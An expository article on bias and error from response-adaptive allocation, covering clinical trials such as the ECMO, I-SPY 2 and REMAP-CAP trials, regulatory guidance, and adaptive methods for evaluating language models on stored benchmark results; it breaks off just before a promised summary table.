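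Robertson and colleagues quote the conclusion that a trend matters only if it changes the success probability by more than 25%. If that means a quarter of the starting rate rather than 25 percentage points, the threshold here is only 7.5 points. That reading fits the results, because false alarms under the more aggressive rules were already substantial when the rates rose by 8 points.

In simulations by Thall and colleagues, the false alarm rate of unmodified Thompson sampling doubled from 18% to 36% when both success rates rose by 20 points over 200 patients. With equal allocation and the same constant checking, the false alarm rate rose only from 24% to 25%. Drift also made Thompson sampling more biased than equal allocation, reversing the order seen without drift. For treatments 10 points apart, Thompson sampling overstated the gap by 8.0 points and equal allocation by 5.8. Early stopping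 caused most of the bias in the trials without drift, but adaptive allocation made the bias considerably worse when success rates were changing.

The damage can be milder when the allocation is less aggressive or the analysis adjusts for time. Yarnell, Fowler and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 pandemic surges can induce bias in trials using response adaptive randomization*, simulated four-arm trials with changes in death rates based on data from New York, Spain and Italy. The bias in the odds ratio, a measure of how much a treatment changes the odds of dying, ranged from 0.3% to 11% of its value. It was largest when a surge coincided with an effective treatment and the analysis ignored time. Adjusting for time reduced the bias without causing more false alarms.

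### Analyses that allow for drift

The simplest correction is to compare the candidates within blocks of time and average the differences. In the example with two equal models, the gap is zero in each half, so the average gap is zero too. This works only if the allocation probabilities stay constant within each block, so the developer has to update them after every 50 or 100 runs, say, rather than after each one. Every block must also include both candidates.

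Analysis by block is less precise when the runs within each block are split more unevenly between the models. Weighting the two halves by their precision gives a standard error of 7.5 points in the example, compared with 6.8 if both models had received 50 runs in each half. If A had received 98 of the last 100 runs, the standard error would be 9.6 points, because two runs of B provide very little information about the second half. Robertson and colleagues note that analysis by block can eliminate the extra false alarms but makes a trial less efficient.

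A randomisation test needs no assumption about the shape of the trend. It estimates how large a gap the allocation rule would produce by chance if the candidates were interchangeable.

1. Keep the list of passes and failures in the order in which they occurred.
2. Run the allocation rule again on this list. It assigns each run to a candidate at random, using the same probabilities as it would in a real test, and then sees the recorded result.
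3. Calculate the gap between the candidates in this imaginary test.
4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions with a gap at least as large as the real one.

The recorded list already includes any trend, so the trend affects every imaginary test in the same way as the real one. Villar and colleagues used 500 repetitions for each trial with the forward-looking Gittins index. The false alarm rate stayed between 4.4% and 4.8%, whether the success rates were constant or rose by 24 percentage points.

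The randomisation test can lose a lot of power. In trials with 150 patients, success rates of 30% and 70%, and no drift, it detected the difference 61% of the time, compared with 81% for the adjusted standard test. Trials with equal allocation detected it 99% of the time. The loss is especially large when allocation probabilities vary a lot, because the allocation rule then often produces large gaps by chance, which makes a real difference stand out less.

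With a 24-point upward trend, the standard test's power rose to 98%, while the randomisation test's stayed at 59%. The standard test's power rose because drift exaggerated the gap between treatments, as it does when the treatments are equal, not because the test became better at finding real differences.

For a developer, "interchangeable" is a stricter condition than having the same overall pass rate. If model A is better at coding items and model B at mathematics, swapping the models could have changed the recorded results, even if both pass 70% overall. Drawing a random item for each run avoids this problem. The test also requires a randomized allocation rule, so it cannot be used with one that always picks the current leader.

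A developer can also include the trend in a statistical model. When Villar and colleagues modelled the correct kind of trend, the false alarm rate under the Gittins rule was 1.4%, or 4.6% after a correction for small samples. With a 16-point trend and success rates that started at 30% and 70%, the corrected model had 74% power, compared with 60% for the randomisation test and over 99% for equal allocation with a similar model. But the developer has to guess the shape of the trend, and a wrong guess could leave some of the bias.

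### The dispute over adaptive allocation

*Outcome-Adaptive Randomization* (Edward Korn and Boris Freidlin, 2011) compared tempered Thompson sampling with fixed splits between two treatments. Korn and Freidlin concluded that it was worse than a 1:1 split for future patients and offered "modest to no benefit" to those in the trial. Thall and colleagues point out that the simulated trials could not stop early, whereas real trials usually can. Zhu and colleagues list other assumptions that could change the conclusion, including that the existing treatment is never better than the new one.

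Michael Proschan and Scott Evans went further in *Resist the Temptation of Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2020), discouraging the method's use in clinical trials because it "causes numerous problems that more than offset any potential benefits". They expected drift mainly in trials that last for years and in outbreaks of infectious disease, and argued that adaptive allocation rules out most standard methods of analysis.

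Sofía Villar, David Robertson and William Rosenberger replied in 2021 with *The Temptation of Overgeneralizing Response-Adaptive Randomization*, which argued that the rules differ so much, and depend so much on the type of trial, that no general verdict on them can be accurate. The simulations support this, since the same trend that raises the false-alarm rate to almost 25% under one rule has practically no effect under another.

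This is a good defence of adaptive allocation in general but a weak one of Thompson sampling. In the two-arm simulations, the rules that withstand drift and rarely favour the worse treatment are mostly the ones that hardly adapt. The square-root rule gave the better treatment only 17 more patients out of 200 and produced one extra success. Proschan and Evans's objections apply fully to the rules that move most of the budget, which would also save a developer the most runs on weak models.

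Robertson and colleagues accept in their *Rejoinder* that adaptive allocation, used alone, can need more patients than equal allocation to reach the same power. This happens, for example, when outcomes are normally distributed with the same variance in both groups. They see adaptive allocation as one part of a design that may also include early stopping, a burn-in and a protected control group.

*Statistical Methods in Medical Research* published a collection of 19 papers on adaptive allocation in 2025 and 2026. In the closing editorial of September 2026, Robertson and colleagues write that discussion has started to move from whether to use it to how and when, and that no single design suits every trial. *A practical review of response-adaptive randomization* (Mei, Xu and colleagues, 2026), also in the collection, identifies missing data and repeated measurements as problems that researchers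 have neglected.

The accuracy of the estimates has also received little attention. Song and colleagues found that 26 of the 32 studies for which power was relevant had measured it, and 23 of 32 had measured false alarm rates. Only 8 of 35 had measured bias, and 5 of 12 had checked whether confidence intervals contained the true value as often as they should. The medical literature therefore contains much more evidence on whether an adaptive trial can detect a difference than on how accurately it measures one. A developer who needs to know the size of the gap between models will usually have to simulate its own test, with plausible pass rates and some drift.

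## Clinical trials that used adaptive allocation

Investigators in a real trial never learn the true success rates, so they can't measure the error in their estimates the way a researcher who sets the rates in a simulation can. At best, they can compare their estimates with the results of later trials of the same treatment, as is possible for several well-known adaptive trials.

### Eleven infants and one control

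In the early 1980s, at least 80% of newborns with one severe form of respiratory failure died under conventional treatment. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) pumps a baby's blood through a machine that adds oxygen, which gives the lungs time to recover. Bartlett et al. (1985) compared the two treatments in *Extracorporeal circulation in neonatal respiratory failure*, using the randomised play-the-winner rule. They chose this rule because each infant's outcome would be known quickly and they expected most infants on ECMO to live and most on conventional treatment to die.

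The rule works like drawing balls from an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. For each infant, someone draws a ball, gives the matching treatment and puts the ball back. If the infant survives, they add another ball for the same treatment. If the infant dies, they add a ball for the other treatment.

The first infant got ECMO and survived, so two of the three balls were then for ECMO. The second was assigned conventional treatment and died, which made it three of four. The next ten were all assigned ECMO and survived. The trial ended with 11 infants on ECMO and one on conventional treatment.

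A split this uneven was quite likely. If ECMO always worked and conventional treatment never did, every result would add an ECMO ball, and at most one of the 12 infants would get conventional treatment in about 32% of repetitions.

It is hard to say how strong the evidence was, because two reasonable versions of the same randomisation test fall on either side of the usual 5% limit. If the treatments made no difference, the only infant to die would be the only control one time in 12, so an ordinary exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 8.3%. A randomisation test, which reruns the urn on the recorded outcomes, gives 3.8%, or 5.1% if it also counts the cases in which all 12 infants are assigned to ECMO, since those have just as many survivors on ECMO as the real trial.

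Many doctors accepted the result anyway, and hospitals set up ECMO teams. *The Story of ECMO*, a later retrospective, calls this the critical clinical trial. Many scientists were unconvinced, because one unusually sick baby in the control group could have produced the same result. People still cite the trial as a key reason not to use adaptive allocation, according to Robertson and colleagues, who largely blame the controversy for how rarely trials used the method over the next 20 years.

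A second trial, which James Ware described in 1989, gave each infant an equal chance of ECMO or conventional treatment until four infants in one group had died. Four of the ten infants on conventional treatment died, and none of the nine on ECMO did. The doctors then gave ECMO to 20 more infants, and 19 survived. The control group's death rate of 40% was far below the rate expected from past experience, so comparing ECMO only with historical figures would have exaggerated its benefit.

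A British trial of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in 185 infants in the 1990s used fixed allocation throughout. About 32% of the ECMO group died, compared with 59% of the control group. Elbourne et al. (2002), in *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infants*, pooled four trials and found that ECMO cut the risk of death by 56%. They noted that unusual designs made two of the trials difficult to interpret.

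The 1985 trial therefore favoured the right treatment but gave a poor idea of how much better it was. All 11 babies treated with ECMO survived, compared with 68% in the British trial. Some of that difference arose because the British trial included babies with a hole in the diaphragm, whom ECMO helps less.

### Guaranteeing some controls

Roy Tamura and colleagues reported a trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine in 1994 that used the same urn rule but began with a burn-in of fixed allocation. Robertson and colleagues explain that the burn-in was meant to prevent large imbalances between the groups.

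Even a very short burn-in would have made the ECMO result much clearer. Suppose the first six infants had been split evenly, all three controls had died, and the other nine infants had all survived on ECMO. The exact test would have given a p-value of 1 in 220, or about 0.5%, instead of 8.3%. But two more babies would have had the treatment that the investigators expected to fail. A developer can get the same protection by running a weak model a few extra times.

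### Drugs that graduated from I-SPY 2

Cancer trials that matched drugs to tumour types brought adaptive allocation back to prominence. The BATTLE trial in lung cancer assigned its first patients equally among four treatments, then assigned later patients more often to the treatments that had worked best in patients with similar tumour markers.

I-SPY 2 tests drugs in women with breast cancer who have chemotherapy before surgery. A treatment succeeds if no invasive cancer remains at surgery, a result called a pathological complete response. The trial divides tumours into eight subtypes using two receptor tests and a genetic test. Within each subtype, about a fifth of patients get standard treatment. The rest are more likely to get a drug if it has a high posterior probability of beating standard treatment in that subtype.

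After each update, the investigators use a statistical model to estimate the drug's probability of success in a 300-patient trial for each of ten groups of patients, each made up of one or more subtypes. If the probability reaches 85% in any group, the drug "graduates" and leaves the trial. If it falls below 10% in every group, the investigators drop the drug. Graduation combines stopping on a good result with choosing the best of ten groups, and both tend to inflate the estimate.

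Hope Rugo and colleagues reported in 2016 that veliparib, given with the chemotherapy drug carboplatin, had graduated for triple-negative breast cancer, which lacks all three usual drug targets. BrighTNess, a 634-patient trial that Sibylle Loibl and colleagues reported in 2018, then tested the combination in the same disease with the same measure of success but fixed allocation.

| Treatment | Response rate in I-SPY 2 | Response rate in BrighTNess |
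|---|---|---|
| Standard chemotherapy | 26% | 31% |
| With carboplatin | Not tested | 58% |
| With carboplatin and veliparib | 51% | 53% |

The combination's advantage over standard chemotherapy was 25 percentage points in I-SPY 2 and 22 in BrighTNess. Selection might explain the 3-point shortfall, but so might chance, which would typically make the two estimates differ by about 12 points, judging by the published margins of error.

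The estimate held up well, but carboplatin without veliparib did at least as well as the combination, so veliparib apparently contributed nothing. I-SPY 2 could not have shown this, because none of its patients received carboplatin without veliparib. A developer has the same problem if a candidate model differs from the current one in two ways, such as new training data and a new system prompt. Correcting for selection bias would not show which change helped.

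Neratinib, which is harder to check, graduated for HER2-positive, hormone-receptor-negative tumours with an estimated response rate of 56%, compared with 33% for standard treatment. Its predicted chance of success had to reach 85% for it to graduate, but John Park and colleagues gave a final figure of 79% in 2016. Selection would produce a decline after graduation, but one this small could easily be due to chance.

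ExteNET, the large trial that led to neratinib's approval, does not test that estimate because it had different patients, a different comparison and a different outcome. Its patients had already had surgery and a course of the drug trastuzumab, and they then took either neratinib or a placebo for a year. After two years, 93.9% of the neratinib group and 91.6% of the placebo group were alive and free of invasive cancer. Most of the benefit appeared in patients with hormone-receptor-positive tumours, whereas the drug had graduated in patients with hormone-receptor-negative tumours. The gap between the 23-point estimate and ExteNET's 2-point difference is therefore not evidence for or against selection bias.

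### REMAP-CAP and the pandemic

REMAP-CAP began as a trial of treatments for severe pneumonia, and its investigators adapted it for COVID-19 in 2020. It tests several kinds of treatment at once, such as steroids, antivirals and drugs that calm the immune system, and a patient can receive a random assignment for each kind. The allocation probabilities change with the results, and the comparison of a treatment with the control ends when the posterior probability that the treatment is better exceeds 99%.

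Drift was a serious risk, because standard care, the virus and the patients reaching intensive care were all changing. The main analysis therefore included a term for each two-week period:

log-odds of a better outcome = hospital + age + sex + two-week period + treatment

If patients did better in one fortnight because care had improved, the period term accounted for the improvement equally across treatments. The model also assumed that neighbouring periods were similar, which kept the estimates stable when a fortnight had few patients. Adjusting for period removes the false lead that drift can create, as long as each treatment's effect on the odds stays the same over time. If a drug worked better in the first wave than in the second, the analysis would average the two effects, with weights that depended partly on the allocation.

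In November 2020, the immune drug tocilizumab met the criterion for superiority and the investigators stopped assigning patients to the control group. The first report, from 2021, covered 353 patients on tocilizumab, 48 on the similar drug sarilumab and 402 controls. The odds ratio for a better outcome was 1.64 for tocilizumab and 1.76 for sarilumab. Later in 2021, an update with 972 patients on tocilizumab and 485 on sarilumab lowered these figures to 1.46 and 1.50.

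Both estimates fell by about a quarter on the logarithmic scale. Stopping on a good result could explain this. Uneven allocation probably mattered little for tocilizumab, because the tocilizumab and control groups were similar in size. But the falls were within the margins of error of the first estimates, and patients and care may also have changed.

The update may not have removed all the exaggeration either. The control group had only 418 patients in the update, so if the controls had done worse by chance before November 2020, hardly any were added afterwards to correct the estimate. A dropped model's score has the same problem because it is no longer updated. The later tocilizumab patients also had no controls from the same weeks, so their comparison with the control group relied heavily on how the statistical model adjusted for changes over time.

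Tocilizumab reduced deaths less in RECOVERY, a British trial with fixed allocation and 4,116 patients, than in REMAP-CAP's first report. In RECOVERY, 31% of patients on tocilizumab died within 28 days, compared with 35% of those on usual care. In REMAP-CAP's report, 28% of patients on tocilizumab died in hospital, compared with 36% of controls. REMAP-CAP's patients were all in intensive care and most of RECOVERY's were not, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to early stopping.

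### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published the final version of *Adaptive Design Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biologics Guidance for Industry* in December 2019. It remains in force but is not legally binding. FDA asks companies to control false positives, produce reliable estimates, specify the design completely in advance and restrict access to interim results. The plan should cover when the interim analyses will happen, what they may change, the exact rule for making those changes and the statistical methods.

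FDA acknowledges that researchers have studied bias in estimates less than false positives. It says a company should plan from the start to use a method for correcting the bias if one exists. Otherwise, the company should work out how large the bias could be and present its estimates and confidence intervals with suitable warnings. The bias also affects secondary outcomes that are correlated with the outcome that guided the adaptation. By the same logic, a developer who drops models based on a cheap coding benchmark should expect the remaining models' scores on a related, more expensive benchmark to overstate their performance.

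*E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (June 2025) is a draft guideline for trials meant to confirm that a treatment works. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for drug regulators around the world. ICH generally expects the main estimate to have "limited to no bias", even if this makes it somewhat less precise, and confidence intervals to have their stated coverage. It recommends methods that stay valid if the team departs from its planned rule, for example because the leading dose turns out to have an unexpected safety problem.

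ICH is particularly wary of response-adaptive randomisation, and describes time trends as perhaps its most worrying weakness. It suggests changing the allocation at only one or a few interim analyses and combining the results from each stage with weights fixed in advance. It also accepts randomisation tests as a solution, but warns that they may reduce statistical power. It notes that an allocation rule based only on efficacy can leave too little data on a treatment that is slightly less effective but safer. A developer choosing between a more capable model and a safer one could have the same problem.

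*EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that drug companies welcomed the draft overall but complained that it would require more justification for adaptive designs than for conventional ones. According to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*, the ICH assembly of June 2026 adopted a different guideline as final.

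The third document, FDA's draft *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026), bears directly on the Bayesian argument that the allocation rule does not matter. If a company uses Bayesian methods mainly to run a complex adaptive design, FDA suggests setting the required posterior probability so that the false positive rate stays at or below a chosen limit, typically 2.5%. The company should then examine bias and coverage over many simulated trials, as it would for a conventional analysis.

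If the prior summarises real outside evidence, a company can agree with FDA to rely on the posterior probability directly. The company then calculates bias and coverage as averages over the prior, and should check how they change under other plausible priors, including pessimistic ones. FDA warns that the choice of prior matters most in small trials and at early interim analyses, and suggests that a sceptical prior, which treats very large effects as unlikely, can counteract early lucky results. In both cases, the company must fix the prior before the trial begins.

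### What a single trial can reveal

A real trial can show practical failures, such as a control group with only one patient, but it is run only once, so its bias and coverage cannot be measured from its results. A later trial of the same treatment provides little information about bias unless both trials are very large.

Suppose that graduation from a trial like I-SPY 2 inflates a drug's advantage by 6 percentage points on average, and that each drug then has a follow-up trial as large as BrighTNess. If chance differences between the two trials' results are about 12 points per drug, the average drop in advantage from the first trial to the follow-up would reach twice its standard error with around 17 drugs. The follow-up trials would also have to use the same outcome and similar patients, which neratinib's did not.

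Comparisons of this kind also leave out most of the dropped treatments. Companies pay for large trials of drugs that did well, so a good drug that was dropped after a run of bad luck may never get a second test. In the calculation for two equal candidates, the dropped one had the larger bias, and medical follow-up is least likely to uncover this error. Benchmark items can be reused, so a researcher with complete scores for a set of models can repeat an adaptive comparison thousands of times and check the dropped models as well as the winners.

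## Experiments on stored benchmark results

Researchers who have already run every model on every item can test an allocation rule with a replay experiment. The scores form a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. The researchers hide the table and uncover one cell for each run the rule selects. When the budget runs out, they check whether the model the rule picks as best has the highest average in the full table. They repeat this many times and count how often the rule picks the right model. They could also use these repetitions to measure how far the winner's reported score is from its full-table average.

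The full table only estimates how well each model would do on new items. A pass rate of 70% on 1,000 stored items has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so the best of a hundred models in the table may rank first partly by luck.

### UCB-E and predicted scores

Most of the recent work builds on Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2025), in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, first posted in 2024. They adapted UCB-E, a rule for best-arm identification from 2010. It gives the next run to the model with the highest value of

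m + √(a/N)

where m is the model's measured average, N is its number of runs and a is a constant. The rule draws a random item that the model has not yet attempted, and at the end it names the model with the highest average. With a = 1, the allowance is 10 points after 100 runs and 20 points after 25, so a model at 60% after 25 runs has the same priority as one at 70% after 100. For pass rates near 50%, the allowance equals two standard errors. Weak models soon stop getting runs, although the rule never formally drops them.

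Their other algorithm, UCB-E-LRF, also predicts the hidden cells. It uses low-rank factorization, which in its simplest form assigns one number to each model and one to each item, then multiplies the two to predict a score. The algorithm starts with a random 5% of the table and fits the factorization 64 times, each time to a different random part of the known scores. It treats a prediction as uncertain where the 64 fits disagree. The algorithm picks the model whose estimated score plus an allowance for uncertainty is highest, then runs that model on the items with the most uncertain predictions.

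Zhou and colleagues replayed six tables with between 103 and 205 rows each. Some rows were different models and others were one model with different prompts. The items came from AlpacaEval (open-ended instructions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and PIQA (physical common sense). The three baselines chose cells without looking at the results. In one version of AlpacaEval, both adaptive algorithms reached 100% precision after uncovering 8% of the table, while the baselines needed 80% to 90%. Plain UCB-E did slightly better than the version that predicts scores on easy tables. On the hardest tables, predicting scores avoided uncovering about another 10% of the table.

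Each setting was repeated 50 times, so a rule that succeeded every time could still have a true failure rate of almost 6%. To allow for near-ties, Zhou and colleagues also accepted any model within 0.1 or 1 point of the best, or any that a significance test could not distinguish from it.

UCB-E comes with a proof that it finds the best model with probability at least

1 − 2Tm · exp(−(T − m)/(18H))

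Here T is the number of runs, m is now the number of models, and H is the sum of 1/gap² over all the models worse than the best. AlpacaEval is the easiest of the six tables, with H = 966. Even if T covers all 123,970 of its cells, the formula subtracts about 31,000 from 1, so it guarantees nothing. The case for UCB-E therefore rests on the replays. Their weakness is that Zhou and colleagues set a to 1 because it worked best across these same tables, whereas a developer testing new models has no full table on which to tune the rule.

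### Testing the remaining models on the same items

Successive Rejects has no such constant to tune. *Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms* (2026) describes it as a procedure with K − 1 rounds for K models. Each round gives every remaining model the same number of extra runs, then drops the one with the lowest average over all its runs so far. With four models and 400 runs in total, the original schedule drops the first model after it has had 63 runs and the second after it has had 84, and gives the last two 126 runs each.

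*Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs* (Lyu, Nejma and colleagues, 2026) introduces Synchronized Successive Rejects (SySRs), a version of Successive Rejects that tests all the remaining models on the same items, so a run of easy items helps every model equally. The benefit depends on how similar the models are. If their results on the same item have a correlation of 0.7, as in the earlier calculation, the variance of the measured gap falls by 70%, so 30% of the items give the same precision.

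Lyu and colleagues prove that their guarantee improves as the models become more similar. Across 15 standard benchmarks, SySRs had a lower average error rate than every baseline. It also had the smallest worst-case budget for reliably identifying the best model, and could cut the budget needed to find that model to a third.

Developers comparing versions of one model should benefit more than most, because such versions tend to fail the same items. The last two models remaining have also attempted the same items, so differences in item difficulty cannot distort the gap between their scores, though dropping models early still causes some selection error.

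### Putting a price on each run

UCB-E and SySRs both measure cost in runs, but a run on a large model can cost many times as much as one on a small model. Xie, He and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices*, charge for each run at published API prices. Their rule, GittinsEval, converts money into benchmark points at a rate the developer sets. It then gives each candidate an index. If the developer already had another model with a known score, the index is how high that score would have to be before more runs on the candidate were no longer worth their price.

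The answer is easiest to calculate when a candidate has one batch of items left. Let S be its score after that batch, and let c be the batch's price in points. The index is the value α at which

average of max(S − α, 0) = c

The left side is the average improvement the batch could bring over the known alternative. Suppose the candidate's estimated score is 70% and the last batch will typically move it by 3 points. The index is 71.8% if the batch costs the equivalent of half a point, and 68.6% if it costs 2 points. A candidate that is expensive to test can therefore rank below a cheaper one with a lower estimated score. When more batches remain, the calculation works backwards from the last one, and a computer can do it before testing starts.

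GittinsEval always tests the candidate with the highest index. Once a candidate has attempted every item, its index is its score, and testing stops when such a candidate has the highest index. This policy is optimal under a normal model with independent candidates if the developer may only choose a fully tested candidate. Xie and colleagues also let the developer choose earlier, by taking the candidate with the highest posterior mean minus one posterior standard deviation. The optimality proof does not cover that choice. Because GittinsEval assumes that candidates are independent, it also does not use the similarity between models, as SySRs does.

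Xie and colleagues measure simple regret, the difference in true score between the best candidate and the chosen one. On GSM8K, PIQA, AlpacaEval and the exam benchmark MMLU, simple regret was often close to zero at 1% to 2% of the cost of the full table. Given a suitable exchange rate between money and points, the stopping rule typically ended the test at 1% to 10% of that cost.

Early luck cannot bias the score of a fully tested winner, as in the earlier calculation for finite benchmarks. But bad early luck can lower the score of a runner-up that GittinsEval stopped testing early, so the reported gap between the two will tend to be too large.

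### Correcting predicted scores

PULSE, from Tolochinsky and colleagues, chooses models the same way as UCB-E but estimates their scores differently. Like UCB-E-LRF, it predicts the hidden cells, then uses each new result to correct the predictions.

Suppose a benchmark has n items and a model has u of them left. PULSE picks one of the u at random and observes the score S, for which it had predicted P. The estimate from this step is

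(passes so far + w × sum of the u predictions + u × (S − wP)) / n

PULSE sets the weight w between 0 and 1 based on earlier results, choosing a low value when the predictions have been poor. Because the new item is chosen at random, u × (S − wP) on average equals the model's actual passes on the u items minus w times the sum of the predictions. The predictions cancel, leaving the model's true total.

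For example, suppose a model has passed 70 of its first 100 items on a benchmark of 300, and would pass 130 of the other 200. Its true pass rate is 66.7%. The predictions give each remaining item a 75% chance of a pass, which is too high, and without correction they imply a pass rate of 73.3%. With w = 1, the step's estimate is 90% if the model passes the next item and 23.3% if it fails. A pass has probability 65%, so the estimate averages 66.7%, the true pass rate.

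The estimate from a single step is very noisy, so PULSE averages the estimates from all the steps at which it picked the model. The noisy early estimates stay in that average. If the predictions are useless and a model finishes all 300 items, PULSE's estimate still has a standard error of about 1.7 points, even though the ordinary pass rate is exact by then.

Tolochinsky and colleagues used stored results for 4,400 models on six benchmarks. They fitted the item part of the predictions to the older half of the models and tested PULSE on the newer half, much as a developer would use results from past models. They then built sets of 1,000 models in which the best model led the second by about 1, 2 or 3 points, and repeated each test 500 times. PULSE needed up to 46% fewer runs than UCB-E to identify the best model 95% of the time.

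Naive-Pooling, a version that treated the predictions as real scores, did worse than both at every budget. UCB-E-LRF doesn't correct its predictions either and still succeeded, but it also measures how uncertain they are and tests the doubtful cells. It did much worse when Zhou and colleagues removed that part on one of their hardest tables.

### Whether PULSE's guarantees cover the winner

Tolochinsky and colleagues describe their estimates as unbiased, but their proof shows this only for each step, given everything before it. The average over steps may still be biased, because the number of steps depends on the results.

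The earlier covariance formula for the bias still applies, but N is now the number of steps and m is the average of their estimates. If w is 0 and the benchmark is very large, each step's estimate nearly equals the new score, so PULSE's estimate is the ordinary pass rate. In the three-run example, it would be about 6 points too low for each model. The bias is probably much smaller after thousands of runs, but the replays did not measure it.

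The confidence interval has a similar complication. With v as a limit on the average variance of the correction term u × (S − wP), the basic result is

P(error ≥ ε and N = K) ≤ 2 · exp(−ε² / (2(v/(Kn²) + 2ε/(3K))))

This limits the chance that the model both ends with exactly K steps and has an estimate that is off by at least ε. The error rate among tests that end with K steps can exceed this limit. If only 1% of tests end with K steps, a limit of 5% would allow the interval to miss in every one of them.

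If the number of steps K depends on the results, the limits for every possible K must be added up. Tolochinsky and colleagues do this in their main theorem, and they also sum over all the models. If the total is at most 5%, then in at least 95% of tests every interval, including the winner's, contains its true value, however many steps each model got.

The drawback is a very wide interval. With four candidates and 400 runs, there are 1,600 limits to add up. If the predictions are useless, the interval for a model with 100 runs is about ±32 points, compared with ±16 for a single K and ±10 for the textbook formula. Even perfect predictions would narrow it only to ±15, because of the second term in the denominator.

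The experiments used UCB-E's allowance with a = 1, rather than these intervals, to choose models. At that setting, the theorem gives no guarantee of finding the best model, because the error probabilities add up to more than 1. As with UCB-E, the evidence that PULSE finds the right model comes from the replays.

### Thompson sampling for choosing prompts

Kher and colleagues use Thompson sampling to choose which prompts to run when estimating how many prompts a system passes reliably, for instance at least 90% of the time. Their rule draws a pass rate for each prompt from its posterior and runs the prompt whose next answer should most reduce the variance of that count. A greedy version uses the posterior means instead of random draws.

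The experiments used stored repeated answers to each prompt and replayed the choice of prompts 1,000 times. On 27 questions from GAIA, greedy allocation needed about 8 answers per prompt to reduce the average error in the count to half a prompt, while the round-robin baseline, which went through the prompts in turn, needed 14. Across GAIA and ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, greedy allocation needed 43% to 44% fewer answers than round-robin. Thompson sampling also needed fewer answers than round-robin on these benchmarks, but usually slightly more than greedy allocation. Its extra exploration seems to bring little benefit when the aim is already to reduce uncertainty.

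These savings depend on how error is measured. Kher and colleagues measured it against the posterior based on all the stored answers. By that standard, after 10 answers per prompt, round-robin's error was 3.4 times greedy's on GAIA and 3.0 times on ALFWorld. Measured against a count of prompts whose stored pass rate exceeded 90%, it was only 1.11 and 1.02 times as large, though that count is unreliable with 20 stored answers per prompt. The experiment therefore shows that greedy allocation quickly reaches the conclusion that all the stored data would support, but it is weaker evidence of how quickly greedy allocation reaches the true result.

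With the threshold at 95%, adaptive allocation saved nothing on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse. The model refused nearly all of them almost every time, but every prompt still needed many answers to confirm that its refusal rate was above 95%. With thresholds of 80% or lower, greedy allocation settled the easy prompts early and saved 54% to 84%.

Kher and colleagues also checked coverage, in a study of two AI judges that rated 100 responses from 1 to 5. They simulated the ratings from each judge's known probabilities, so they knew the true count. With a flexible statistical model, the 90% intervals under adaptive allocation contained the true count in 98% to 100% of repetitions. Under round-robin allocation, coverage for one of the judges was only 78%.

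A more restrictive model assumed that ratings cluster around a single peak, but the other judge often split its ratings between the two ends of the scale. Adaptive allocation concentrated on the responses with split ratings, and coverage fell to between 13% and 23%. The Bayesian argument that the allocation rule doesn't matter assumes a correct model. Here the model was wrong, and adaptive allocation shrank its estimated uncertainty sooner.

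### Comparing two systems prompt by prompt

If the rule chooses prompts separately for each of two systems, the systems end up with different numbers of answers on different prompts. Kher and colleagues warn that part of the measured difference then comes from the allocation. To avoid this, they add the expected reductions in variance for the two systems, pick the prompt with the largest total, and run both systems on it.

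The simulation used 50 prompts. Both systems nearly always failed 34 of them and nearly always passed 6. On the other 10, system A passed 60% of the time and system B 99%.

| Allocation | Chose the better system after 25 runs each | After 50 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | 73.5% | 93.9% |
| Separate greedy choices | 91.8% | 99.8% |
| Joint greedy choices | 84.1% | 99.4% |

Requiring identical prompts makes the rule slower to find the better system, though it still beats round-robin. A developer who wants to report the size of the difference might accept the slower search for a fairer comparison. The simulation did not measure whether the reported difference was more accurate.

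### Thompson sampling across models

The closest published case of Thompson sampling with models as the arms seems to be *FIESTA* (Moss, Moore and colleagues, 2019), which predates large chatbots. It used bandit algorithms to find, either within a fixed budget or at a chosen confidence level, the best of eight models for sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative. One of the algorithms was a variant of Thompson sampling, according to *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026). Xie and colleagues mention a related method, FormatSpread, which uses the Beta version of Thompson sampling to find how much a model's performance varies between equivalent prompt formats.

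The main replay studies of large language models use UCB rules, elimination or indices instead of Thompson sampling. This is reasonable for best-arm identification, but it means the biases of Thompson sampling described in the earlier sections have not been tested directly on benchmark tables.

### When the order of the items matters

Zouhar and colleagues replayed 37 translation contests in which human annotators had scored an average of 15 models on 570 items. One of their rules picks each model with probability proportional to 1 divided by its current rank. With four models and 400 runs, the leader would get about 192 runs and the last model 48 if the ranks never changed. A model that starts badly therefore still has a substantial chance of recovering.

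The experiments compared the final ranking with the ranking from the full table of results, using a rank correlation that gives most weight to the top places. They also tested presenting the items from easiest to hardest.

| Allocation | Random order | Easy items first | Easy items first, adjusted for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.924 | 0.873 | 0.873 |
| By rank | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.903 |
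| Successive Rejects | 0.949 | 0.749 | 0.912 |

With items in random order, both adaptive rules beat equal allocation. With easy items first, the models still in the test move on to harder items and their averages fall, while the dropped models keep their high early scores. This order hurt Successive Rejects most, because by the end it compares models scored on very different ranges of items. The adjustment in the last column treats each score as the sum of the model's quality, the item's difficulty and noise. It then estimates every model's average over the same full set of items.

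Presenting the hardest items first did little harm to the ranking. Even without the adjustment, the rank correlation was 0.939 for allocation by rank and 0.948 for Successive Rejects. This is probably because the leaders then get the easier items, which widens their lead without changing the order. The wider lead doesn't affect the rank correlation, but it would mislead a developer who wanted to know how far ahead the leaders are.

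### What the studies measured

Naming one best model is also too simple when a developer cares about several qualities, such as accuracy and speed. In *Cost-Aware Multi-Objective Bandits*, Xue, Hong and colleagues (2026) look for every configuration that no other beats on all the objectives. They prove an upper limit on the probability of getting this set wrong and, in a separate setting, limit the regret that accumulates during testing.

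The table shows which outcomes each study reports among its main results.

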